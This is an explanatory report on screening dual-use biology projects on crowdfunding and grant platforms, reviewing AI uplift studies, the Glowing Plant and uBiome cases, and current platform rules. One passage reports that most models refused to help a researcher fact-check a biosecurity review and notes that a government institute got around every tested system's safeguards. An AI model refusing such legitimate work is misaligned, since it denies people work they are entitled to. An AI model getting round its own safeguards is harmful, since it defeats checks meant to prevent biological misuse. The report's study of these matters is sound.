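# Screening dual-use biology projects on open funding platforms as AI lowers barriers

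## What are open funding platforms, and what makes a biology project dual-use?

An open funding platform is a website that sets few conditions on who may apply and lets people raise money for projects from the public, donors or regrantors (people who award grants from a budget donors gave them). Biologists use these sites to pay for field trips, DNA sequencing, reagents and equipment. Nearly all of their projects are harmless. A Duke University team, for instance, raised money on Experiment, a site for science projects, to sequence the genome of a small fern.

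Some biology is dual-use, meaning that people do it for a good purpose but its results, materials or methods could also be used to cause harm. Universities, government funders and journals have ways of catching the worrying cases, but an amateur who raises $3,000 online may never go through these checks. That gap probably mattered less when difficult biology took years of training. AI systems now help people with less training, which raises the question of whether funding platforms should screen proposals for accident and misuse risk, and what that screening would look like.

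### From pitch to payout

Experiment, which opened in May 2012 as Microryza, is the largest platform devoted to science crowdfunding, according to *Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi, 2019). A campaign there follows the usual sequence.

1. A researcher writes a project page with a question, a budget, a funding target and a deadline.
2. The platform checks the page before launch. Experiment looks for a clear research question, transparency and relevant expertise, and its *Privacy Policy* provides for verifying some creators' identities.
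3. The page goes public, typically for 30 to 45 days, and visitors pledge money.
4. If pledges reach the target, the site charges the donors and pays the researcher. If they fall short, nobody pays anything.
5. The researcher posts updates, which Experiment calls lab notes.

The last step, sending updates to backers, provides little oversight because most backers could not judge laboratory practice. Experiment's managers and users told Sauermann and colleagues that friends and family make up more than half of backers on average. The managers considered this a safeguard because someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to ask friends and family for support. That is a fair point about fraud, but it does little to prevent accidents, where the researcher and their friends sincerely believe in the project.

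Other platforms differ in who decides and what donors get back. On Kickstarter, the best-known site for reward crowdfunding, backers usually receive a product or a token of thanks. An algorithm approves some projects immediately, and staff review the rest. This review takes up to three business days, or longer if the project needs revision, according to Kickstarter's *How do I prepare to launch my project?* Staff check that a project follows the rules and has a finite goal, but not whether it will succeed. Science is rare on the site, but in 2013 a project to make plants glow raised nearly $500,000 (The Biologist, *Focus on...Crowdfunding science*).

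Manifund is a public grant marketplace run by a US charity. Anyone can post a proposal for any public-benefit project that a charity may legally fund, and its standing categories include "biomedical" and "biosecurity". The applicant signs a grant agreement and receives the money once donors have offered the minimum sum. If a regrantor recommends the project instead, Manifund can pay within days. Manifund describes its approach as betting on ["unproven people, speculative projects, and weird funding mechanisms"]. It especially wants regrantors to consider recipients such as independent researchers.

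The newest kind of platform comes from "decentralised science", a movement that *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes as using blockchain tools and collective governance to fund, conduct and review research. VitaDAO, founded in 2021 to support research on ageing, is an online collective whose members hold digital tokens and vote on research proposals. When a proposal passes, the collective funds the work and issues a further token representing the resulting intellectual property. In one round, members chose four projects by quadratic voting, which VitaDAO's *About VitaLabs* recommends because it favours projects with broad support over those with a few keen backers. The process can be quick, and Methuselah Foundation's *Blockchain and crypto are rewriting the rules about longevity funding* reports that a manager at Newcastle University, whose $285,000 project VitaDAO funded, said it took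 about four weeks from proposal to contract.

Biologists also raise money through sites not designed for research. In 2026 a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) team that had lost federal funding for its long-running study of marmots opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Tips came to about $6,000. Then an anonymous supporter launched a cryptocurrency token and gave the project the trading fees, and the total passed $100,000, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *生物学教授为筹经费开设OnlyFans，靠发这些东西救活了科研团队* (2026). The marmot study poses very little risk, but a rule that binds only science platforms would not have covered this money.

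### How much money, and who raises it

The best figures come from Sauermann and colleagues, who collected data on 725 campaigns launched on Experiment between May 2012 and August 2015. Of the 1,148 people behind the campaigns, 81% were at educational institutions and about 5% were independent. Students alone made up 44%. Half of the campaigns were labelled "biology". Sauermann and colleagues also summarised the results for VoxEU, an economics site, in *Crowdfunding money for research levels the playing field* (2019).

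Forty-eight percent of the projects reached their target, and the median funded project raised $3,105. The mean was $12,652, but it drops to roughly $5,000 without one campaign for a rare childhood disease, which raised $2.6 million of the $4.37 million total.

These data are more than eleven years old, and the 5% figure is especially doubtful. According to VCPost's *San Francisco's uses crowdfunding to to push scientific research* (2014), Experiment at first accepted only people connected to a laboratory or university, and began admitting independent scientists around February 2014. Independents were therefore officially excluded for more than half of the period studied. Their share is probably higher today, though how much higher is unknown. The site now says "Anyone can start a project" and features an amateur biologist who is building tools for molecular cloning.

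Newer figures cover projects and money rather than people. *The 100-Miles for QVOICES Campaign* (Clark, Insalaco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Experiment's total since 2012 is more than 3,000 projects and $12 million. That project count probably includes projects that missed their target, because Y Combinator's undated profile, *Experiment*, lists only 900 supported projects and $9 million. *Attuning Signals in Scientific Crowdfunding* (Hopp, Ooms and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,815 science campaigns to learn what makes them succeed, and found that visible support from experts helped.

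Grants on other platforms are larger. Manifund reports giving $18 million to 520 projects in all fields, an average of about $35,000. Of that total, $5.64 million passed through regrantors. VitaDAO reports giving $4.7 million to 31 projects, an average of about $150,000.

Even $3,105 could pay for worrying work, because little of the money goes to the people doing it. In the average Experiment budget, 60% went on materials, equipment and services and only 3% on the creators' own pay. Crowdfunding adds to the resources of people who already have time and somewhere to work, and a few thousand dollars may be all they still need. Experiment began with such a case. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can crowdfunding help science?*, its co-founder Cindy Wu had worked as a student on a drug against anthrax and wanted $5,000 to try the same idea on other disease-causing bacteria. Her laboratory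 director told her that funding agencies would find the project too small and too risky, and paid for it out of another grant. Her purpose was medical and she had a university laboratory around her, but no one could have told either from the amount she wanted.

### What the risk terms mean

A hypothetical project helps distinguish the terms. A retired teacher asks for $3,000 to find out which tomato varieties in her town's allotments resist a common leaf mould. She will collect diseased leaves, grow the mould in a spare room, test it on a few plants of each variety, and publish a ranking of the varieties and a map of who grows what.

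*Biosafety* means the practices that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. For the teacher, this means sealing her samples and changing her shoes so that she does not carry spores into healthy plots.

*Biosecurity* means the practices that prevent theft or deliberate misuse of biological agents, materials and knowledge. For someone growing mould in a spare room, it includes a lock that stops a neighbour with a grudge from taking a dish to a rival's greenhouse. Someone can be good at biosafety and bad at biosecurity, or the reverse, so a spotless room can still be insecure if the door is left open.

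An *information hazard* is a risk created when true information spreads to people who could use it to cause harm. Once the map is online, the neighbour knows which plots hold the weakest plants, and the lock no longer helps much.

The project is therefore *dual-use research*, because both a gardener and a vandal could use the same ranking. *Dual-use research of concern* (DURC) is the subset of dual-use life science research that someone could misapply, with little or no change, to pose a significant threat. The project is not DURC because its worst outcome is a poor tomato harvest.

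Both labels depend on what other people could do with the teacher's work, not on her intentions, which are good. Because so much ordinary biology is dual-use in the broad sense, a platform that rejected every dual-use project would also reject the tomato project. The hard part is finding the few projects of concern among the many that are merely dual-use. Governments also set their own limits. For example, a US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain listed ways and could have serious consequences.

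Open platforms can also make the details of a hazardous project public. A government funder normally keeps an application confidential while experts read it, but a crowdfunding page is public and meant to attract pledges, so its creator has good reason to explain the method well. Manifund publishes the recipient, project description, amount and regrantor's reasons for each grant, though it accepts that some grants are unsuitable for publication. It argues, correctly, that openness invites public feedback. A microbiologist who reads the page may spot a danger that the staff missed, but by then everyone else can read it too.

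### The usual chain of checks, and where it breaks

A biologist at a university with a government grant passes several checks, none of them designed to work alone.

A researcher's employer is the first to review a project. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has separate committees for research on people, on animals, and with biohazards or other hazardous materials. The last of these, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), matters most for dual-use biology. Texas A&M University-Kingsville's *IBC FAQs* list what such a committee must review, including infectious agents in all but the lowest risk group and toxins above certain amounts. The committee also checks the researcher's judgement of how much containment the work needs.

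Then the funder's reviewers read the plan. They mainly judge scientific merit, but according to The Biologist, research councils have also "acted as a barrier to the funding of unethical or dangerous research". Next, many makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice known as synthesis screening. Finally, after the work is done, a journal's editors can ask for proof of ethical approval or object to a dangerous level of detail.

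Raising the money online changes this chain in different ways for different people.

| Check | University scientist with a government grant | University scientist who crowdfunds | Unaffiliated person who crowdfunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's committees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Funder's expert review | Yes | Platform's own check only | Platform's own check only |
| Supplier | Where the supplier screens | Where the supplier screens | Where the supplier screens |
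| Journal | On submission | On submission | Only if the person submits to one |

Most people who crowdfund science belong in the middle column, at least on the old figures. The marmot team still has a university behind it (UCLA), as does VitaDAO's grantee (Newcastle). Even these projects don't fit the column perfectly, because a university's oversight may not cover the fundraising. When Clark and colleagues crowdfunded a study of cancer survivors, their university's ethics board approved the research but had no authority over the fundraising. That hardly matters for a survey, but if a project carries an information hazard, the fundraising page is the part one would most want somebody to review.

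Sauermann and colleagues doubted whether all creators, especially those outside academia, understand and follow the guidelines for responsible research. They also noted that crowds may fund work in legal or political grey zones. Some creators said traditional funders would not support their projects, whose topics included developing molecules that can cause mutations in humans.

Criminal law and the rules on possessing the most dangerous agents apply to unaffiliated people too, and a community laboratory may enforce its own house rules. But these laws mostly take effect only after someone has obtained the material or done harm, and many amateurs work at home, where no laboratory's rules apply. A supplier sees an order but not the plan it belongs to, and a journal may never see the project at all. The funding platform may well be the only organisation that reads the whole plan before the project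 is funded.

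## How much has AI lowered the skill needed for biological work?

AI has made untrained people much better at the parts of biology done on a computer. It seems to have helped them much less at the laboratory bench, although the best evidence on that comes from models released in mid-2025, which are now badly out of date. Researchers call this help *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. They measure it separately for *in silico* work, done only on a computer, and *wet lab* work, which involves physical biological material.

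### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest wet-lab study is a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

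The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could not ask anyone for help, even online. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers probably don't explain the outcome.

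Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core workflow. The trial found no evidence that AI helped people finish (P = 0.759).

AI did seem to help with intermediate steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was statistically significant. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them, all except finishing the DNA assembly. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, they estimated that the AI group's success rate was on average about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.74 times (AI made things worse) to 2.62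 times.

Only nine of the 153 participants finished, which is too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core workflow, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result was still informative because it was so far from what was predicted. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

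Earlier hands-on studies were too small to overturn the larger trial's findings. Hong and colleagues put such pilots at ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried a routine genetic modification of bacteria.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more optimistic account of what novices can do. It reports that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with AI, and that those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between heavier AI use and success in growing cells and did not find one. The institute published no success rates or comparison group for these studies, so the Active Site trial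 deserves more weight.

### Novices at a computer

The gains from AI are much larger on written and computational tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for some tasks. Like the Active Site trial, it compared AI with the internet alone.

With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. This is a big improvement, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

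Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' advantage may come from having more time.

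AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. So the novices missed much of the help available to them, and they could improve just by learning to use the same models better.

AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology problem. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right literature. An error in the instructions makes the result hard to interpret, but the explanation is plausible, because much of the help AI gives beginners is in finding and explaining what they need to read.

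The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain in planning. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for a demanding virology procedure, and those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those using only the internet. The institute also reports that the best models outscored human experts by almost 90% on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong.

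These results are compatible with the Active Site trial, because a person can write a feasible plan and still fail to keep the cells alive. It is harder to explain what stopped the people in the laboratory. The cause matters because if the obstacle was bad advice, better AI will remove it.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Many people see it as the main reason AI won't turn a beginner into a capable biologist. A beginner can read about a technique but still has to learn it by hand. The trial offers some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the physical work.

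SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, thinks people have put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time to acquire, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
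| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real obstacle for novices, but they claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills at the top. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

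The argument works well for individual skills but less well for a whole project. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But after up to 156 hours in a well-stocked laboratory, 94% of participants had not completed the core workflow. The degree figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because students have instructors who correct their mistakes. The novices in the trial had nobody to do that, which is closer to the position of someone working alone in a garage.

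In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, published a closer analysis of why the novices had failed, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026). It is based on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, a purely computational problem that an AI model could in principle solve.

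The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were among the materials they requested. But their notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve people made the correct DNA, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. Poor lab technique therefore explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

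About six in ten novices who started with a workable plan still failed, and the 41% success rate may overstate what novices can do with such a plan, since those who chose well were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Even so, a large share of the failures came before the bench work began, and the AI models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. If so, the 2025 result understates what a novice could do today, but it is unknown by how much, because the comparison tested the newer models' advice without having a new group of people try the bench work.

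### What newer models can do

AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic sorts biological risk into two levels. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at the same level, "with some uncertainty".

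A company's rating of its own model is weaker evidence than a trial, because it rests mostly on tests of knowledge and planning and because the company has reasons both to play down a risk and to err on the side of caution. But outside testing also shows that models are still improving. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested on three of four sets of biology questions.

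The improvement is uneven across tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared PhD biologists with AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. OpenAI saw something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Two experts in pandemic science, whom OpenAI invited to test a version without safeguards, concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Small crowdfunded projects often apply established methods to a new sample or species, which is the kind of work AI helps with most.

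Safeguards limit what the public gets from these models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic relaxed the restrictions on ordinary biology in August 2026, so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, but still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

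These blocks can hinder legitimate users. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, reports in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that nearly every model he tried refused to help him fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Determined users still have options, because the UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and downloadable models are especially hard to protect. A funding platform therefore can't assume that an AI company has already stopped the worrying applicants.

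### Novices or trained biologists?

Most uplift studies recruit novices, and there is a reasonable case for that because untrained people vastly outnumber biologists. If the same tiny fraction of each group wanted to cause harm, nearly all of those people would be untrained, so a tool that made them capable would matter a great deal.

The case for worrying about trained people first is that they need less help from AI. A biologist can ask a precise question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out good advice, so a better model helps biologists before it helps beginners. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have had the same ability for a year or more. Two past cases also support this concern. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and US investigators blamed the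 anthrax letters of 2001 on a government biodefence scientist.

Recent misuse cases also involve people who already knew some biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted five potential attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of them, researchers wanted help with work to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic linked the cases to states of concern but did not consider them evidence of an imminent threat. It also noted that a user's intent is hard to judge. But such cases are a poor guide to how many people attempting misuse already know biology, because a company sees only the attempts it catches.

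There is little data on how much AI helps trained biologists. Anthropic ran a virology planning trial with biologists for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. The even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so newer models did not always do better. No participant produced a complete plan. The trial tested only planning, and no published wet-lab trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists. METR's account of the Active Site trial gives part of the reason, which is that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success at original research is harder to define.

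Funding platforms mostly deal with people between these extremes. Sauermann and colleagues found that many campaign creators on Experiment were students. A biology student who has handled cells but never designed a project alone has the basic skills but lacks judgement, and AI is best at supplying something resembling it. I suspect this group gains more at the bench than the novices in the trial did, but nobody has tested this.

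### Tools that design proteins and genomes

Besides chatbots, the relevant AI includes biological design tools, which learn from protein structures or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. A researcher describes the properties a molecule should have, the tool generates candidates, and the researcher makes and tests the best ones. Chemists and doctors want these tools for designing enzymes and medicines. Some of the tools now work on whole genomes, and Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used AI to design a synthetic virus in 2026.

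Until recently, people needed programming skill and specialist knowledge to use these tools well. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose AI agents are removing that requirement, because an agent can run the specialist tool for a less experienced user. The general models are also becoming good at this work themselves. According to *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading specialists on a test of relating biological sequences to their functions.

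Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a design tool by excluding some data from its training. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute judged this effective for protein models that anyone can download, but found that the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

Turning a digital design into a working organism is still difficult. Someone must obtain the DNA, which may be harder for suppliers to assess when the sequence is new, and then do the kind of bench work that most people in the Active Site trial failed to complete. For now, these tools probably expand what a competent laboratory can attempt more than what a beginner can finish.

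### What changes for a funder

More applicants can now attempt real laboratory work. In the trial, people with AI started more of the tasks and got further through them, but finished no more often. The trial gave everyone a laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether they could acquire them, but a grant pays for both. A platform should therefore expect more projects that make a serious start and stall partway.

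That is fairly reassuring about deliberate misuse, which usually requires a finished product, but much less so about accidents. Someone who gets halfway through a project has already handled living material, perhaps for weeks, and may not know what a careful person would have done differently. Novices can also be wrong when they feel certain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when AI-assisted novices said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

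A well-written proposal is also weaker evidence of what the person submitting it knows. Before AI, writing a sound plan took much of the knowledge needed to carry it out. Now the retired teacher with the tomato plants could send in a plan that reads like a plant pathologist's, with controls, a budget and a paragraph on containment, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the text whether she understood all of it or copied it from a chatbot. Photographs of earlier experiments, past results or a short conversation about what might go wrong would now be more informative than another page of text.

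AI has also made university affiliation a less useful guide to an applicant's skill, because people outside universities can now attempt more than a funder might assume. Affiliation is still as good a sign of supervision as it was, since applicants at a university have a biosafety committee, while those working at home have only whatever safety advice the AI gives.

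## What do open funding platforms check now?

Open funding platforms mostly check who the applicant is, whether the project page is honest and what backers will get. The large general sites have almost no rules about laboratory work. Kickstarter adopted the best-known rule on engineered organisms in 2013 after a single controversial campaign, and the rule covered only rewards to backers.

### The Glowing Plant campaign

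In spring 2013, three entrepreneurs asked for $65,000 on Kickstarter to make plants that glow in the dark. They planned to give thale cress, a small plant common in research, a gene originally from fireflies. Anyone who pledged $40 or more would get seeds to grow at home (Dzieza, 2013, *Plants That Glow in the Dark Spark Heated Debate*). The campaign closed on 7 June with $484,013, the total given in the Center for Genetics and Society's *A Kickstop for Synthetic Biology?*. By then the team had offered about 6,000 packets of seeds, according to *Glowing Plants*, Scientific American's interview with project leader Antony Evans.

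ETC Group, an environmental watchdog, objected to the seeds, warning that the project would scatter engineered plants at random and without control. Popular Science's *Is Kickstarter Hostile To Science?* reports that nearly 14,000 people signed a petition, started on 23 May, asking Kickstarter not to allow bioengineered organisms. ETC Group also opened a counter-campaign, which it called a "Kickstopper", on the rival site Indiegogo and raised a little over $2,000. Kickstarter at first told the critics to take their concerns to the project's organisers, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Kickstarter bans GMO handouts, giving way to anti-synthetic bio campaigns*.

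Allison Snow, an ecologist at Ohio State University who assesses the risks of genetically modified plants, told Dzieza that the glowing plants were unlikely to pose much of a threat, though the gene might persist in plants that could survive in the wild. Glowing uses a lot of energy and gives a plant no advantage, so the plants were very unlikely to become invasive.

But no government agency had to confirm this. The United States divides responsibility for engineered organisms mainly among three agencies. Two had no jurisdiction because the plants were not food and did not resist pests. The third, the Department of Agriculture, said the team's planned method of modifying the plants put them outside its jurisdiction too. The team promised to run its own safety studies, modelled on the department's. When an interviewer for Scientific American asked why his project shouldn't face the same controls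 as a large seed company, Evans said he didn't know what level of testing would be appropriate.

On 31 July, almost two months after the Glowing Plant campaign ended, Kickstarter added a rule that "Projects cannot offer genetically modified organisms as a reward". The rule did not apply to Glowing Plant, which kept the money it had raised and left its offer of seeds in place.

In The Verge's *Kickstarter says it consulted scientists before banning genetically-modified organisms*, co-founder Yancey Strickler explained why the company had banned these organisms as project rewards. Kickstarter had asked a few scientists and biohackers for their views and concluded that scientists had not settled how, or whether, people should release such organisms. It therefore deliberately limited the rule to rewards and still allowed biohacking projects. Strickler said that only a handful of the site's more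 than 100,000 projects would have been relevant, and that the subject was outside Kickstarter's core focus. International Business Times' *Kickstarter Bans GMO Rewards For Crowdfunded Projects* suggested that Kickstarter may also have acted because backers could live in European countries with strict rules on importing modified organisms.

Kickstarter's rule against offering engineered organisms as rewards made sense as a response to Glowing Plant, because mailing living seeds to thousands of people can spread an organism widely. A team could still use Kickstarter money to engineer an organism in a garage, as long as it sent backers something else. The rule would not have addressed a project whose danger lay in the laboratory work or the published results.

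Experiment also treated distribution as the issue with genetically modified organisms. Its co-founder Cindy Wu told International Business Times that the site allowed and even encouraged projects involving them. She said that handing out the organisms wasn't an issue because the site offered no rewards.

Some supporters of synthetic biology petitioned Kickstarter to drop the ban, complaining that it put legal science in the same category as weapons. The Center for Genetics and Society pointed out that Kickstarter also banned sunglasses. Evans said the Glowing Plant team would probably run any later campaigns on a different site, such as Indiegogo, which suggests that one platform's rule achieves little when its competitors don't share it.

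Biological problems eventually stopped the project, which ran out of money four years after the campaign, according to *Whatever Happened to the Glowing Plant Kickstarter?*. The plants needed six new genes to glow well, but the team never managed to insert all six at once, so the best plants glowed very dimly. Evans's company then tried to fund the research by selling scented moss, but the last batch was contaminated and unfit to ship. Evans had a business degree and a background in mobile apps, although his two original co-founders had backgrounds in synthetic biology. Many scientists had doubted the timetable from the start. Backers received 67 updates, and most of those who commented on the last one were supportive.

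### uBiome and the order of events

A campaign on Indiegogo raised a different problem, about when a review should happen. uBiome, a start-up that sequenced the microbes living in and on people's bodies, collected more than $350,000 from the public before any institutional review board (IRB) had approved its plan. Research on people normally goes to an IRB, an independent committee that checks that participants know the risks and that researchers treat them with respect.

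Its founders defended this choice in Scientific American's *Crowdfunding and IRBs*. Their advisers had told them that only federally funded projects, clinical trials and studies meant for peer-reviewed journals needed approval, though the founders said this didn't sound like a great system to them either. They worked in a start-up incubator at the University of California, San Francisco, but could not use the university's review board, and a private one would cost thousands of dollars that they did not have. They did not know how much they would raise, so they decided to apply only if the campaign succeeded, partly because the genetic testing company 23andMe had operated for about four years before it obtained approval.

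Several science bloggers objected to uBiome raising money for research on people before an independent ethics review. By the founders' account, some compared the company to the Tuskegee experiment, in which US researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. The founders replied that they had not yet collected any samples. They later won approval from a private board, after months of correspondence and hundreds of hours of work.

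The founders were right that a pledge harms nobody and that fully reviewing every campaign would waste money, since many never reach their targets. But under their approach, a company that already has $350,000 and backers waiting for results has strong reasons to continue whatever a reviewer finds. A platform could avoid both problems by collecting pledges first and holding the money until the project is approved.

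The founders also proposed a "mini-IRB" for people outside institutions. It would charge a low, fixed fee and confirm within a set time who was responsible for a project, that they had taken ethics training and that participants knew the risks. Research agencies or science crowdfunding sites could pay for it. Such a board would protect study participants, but it would not normally ask whether an organism could escape or whether a stranger could misuse the results. A biology platform would therefore need different questions, though it could use the same fixed fee and deadline.

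### What the current rules cover

In mid-May 2026, Kickstarter's *Our Rules* did not include its ban on modified organisms. The prohibited items included live animals, human or animal body parts and fluids, and anything that claims to treat a serious illness. The list may have changed since, because Kickstarter was in the middle of a contested revision. It introduced new rules around 10 May and withdrew the part about mature content within two weeks, according to *Kickstarter apologises for its criticised adult content rules* (Purchese, 2026).

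In September 2026, Kickstarter's help pages also still barred projects that are illegal, heavily regulated or "potentially dangerous for backers". This rule could exclude work with the most tightly controlled pathogens, but it would probably have missed Glowing Plant, which fell into a gap between regulators' responsibilities. It also protects backers but not the neighbours of a home laboratory.

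Indiegogo's *Content Policy* has no rule on biological research either, although it prohibits medicines, dietary supplements and high-risk medical devices. Its ban on advice that could result in harm might cover an information hazard, if somebody recognised one. GoFundMe's *Terms of Service* (2025) list 21 kinds of prohibited fundraiser, none of which concerns biology or research. The bans on weapons and terrorism would cover an openly malicious campaign, but hardly anyone would post one. A careless but well-meaning project could break no specific rule, although GoFundMe could still remove it under its general power to remove anything that exposes it or its users to harm.

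Patreon differs because supporters usually pay a person monthly, so there may be no project plan to review. Its rules cover harmful and illegal activities, and forbid creators to use the site to direct people to prohibited activities elsewhere. Patreon's *2024 year-end developments from the Policy Team* (2024) proposed further rules for the products, services and benefits that creators offer, so the emphasis is again on what supporters receive.

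Manifund is more open to biology than the general sites. In December 2025, its *Biosecurity* page listed six active projects and a total of $165,000. Staff review every grant before releasing the money and can veto one for any reason, though Manifund expects to defer often to the regrantor's judgement. The stated purpose of the review is to confirm that a grant meets the legal limits on what a charity may fund. A regrantor who knows microbiology might well notice a safety problem, but most of Manifund's regrantors specialise in AI.

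On Experiment, some applicants must satisfy an institution as well as the platform's staff. The University of Waterloo in Canada requires its research office to vet every Waterloo project before it goes on the site, according to the university's undated page *Experiment.com crowdfunding opportunity*. This adds a check at no cost to the platform, but independent applicants have no research office to vet their projects.

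| Platform and date of rules | Rule or policy closest to biology | Who checks, and when | Approval from an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, May 2026 | No live animals, body parts or bodily fluids | An algorithm, and staff for some projects, before launch | None listed |
| Indiegogo, May and June 2026 | No medicines, supplements or high-risk medical devices | Indiegogo and its payment partners before launch; later checks often follow user reports | Not routine, but may ask for official permits |
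| GoFundMe, October 2025 | None | Software and analysts, at any time | None listed |
| Patreon, 2024 to 2026 | General ban on harmful and illegal activities | Staff, sometimes before launch | Unclear |
| Experiment, 2013 statement and undated university page | Allowed modified organisms in 2013 | Staff, before launch | Required at Waterloo; unclear for independent applicants |
| Manifund, March 2025 to May 2026 | Welcomes biomedical and biosecurity projects | Donors or regrantors, then staff before payout | None listed |

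At decentralised science funders such as VitaDAO, the members' vote works as a safety check only if the voters have expert advice on the risks.

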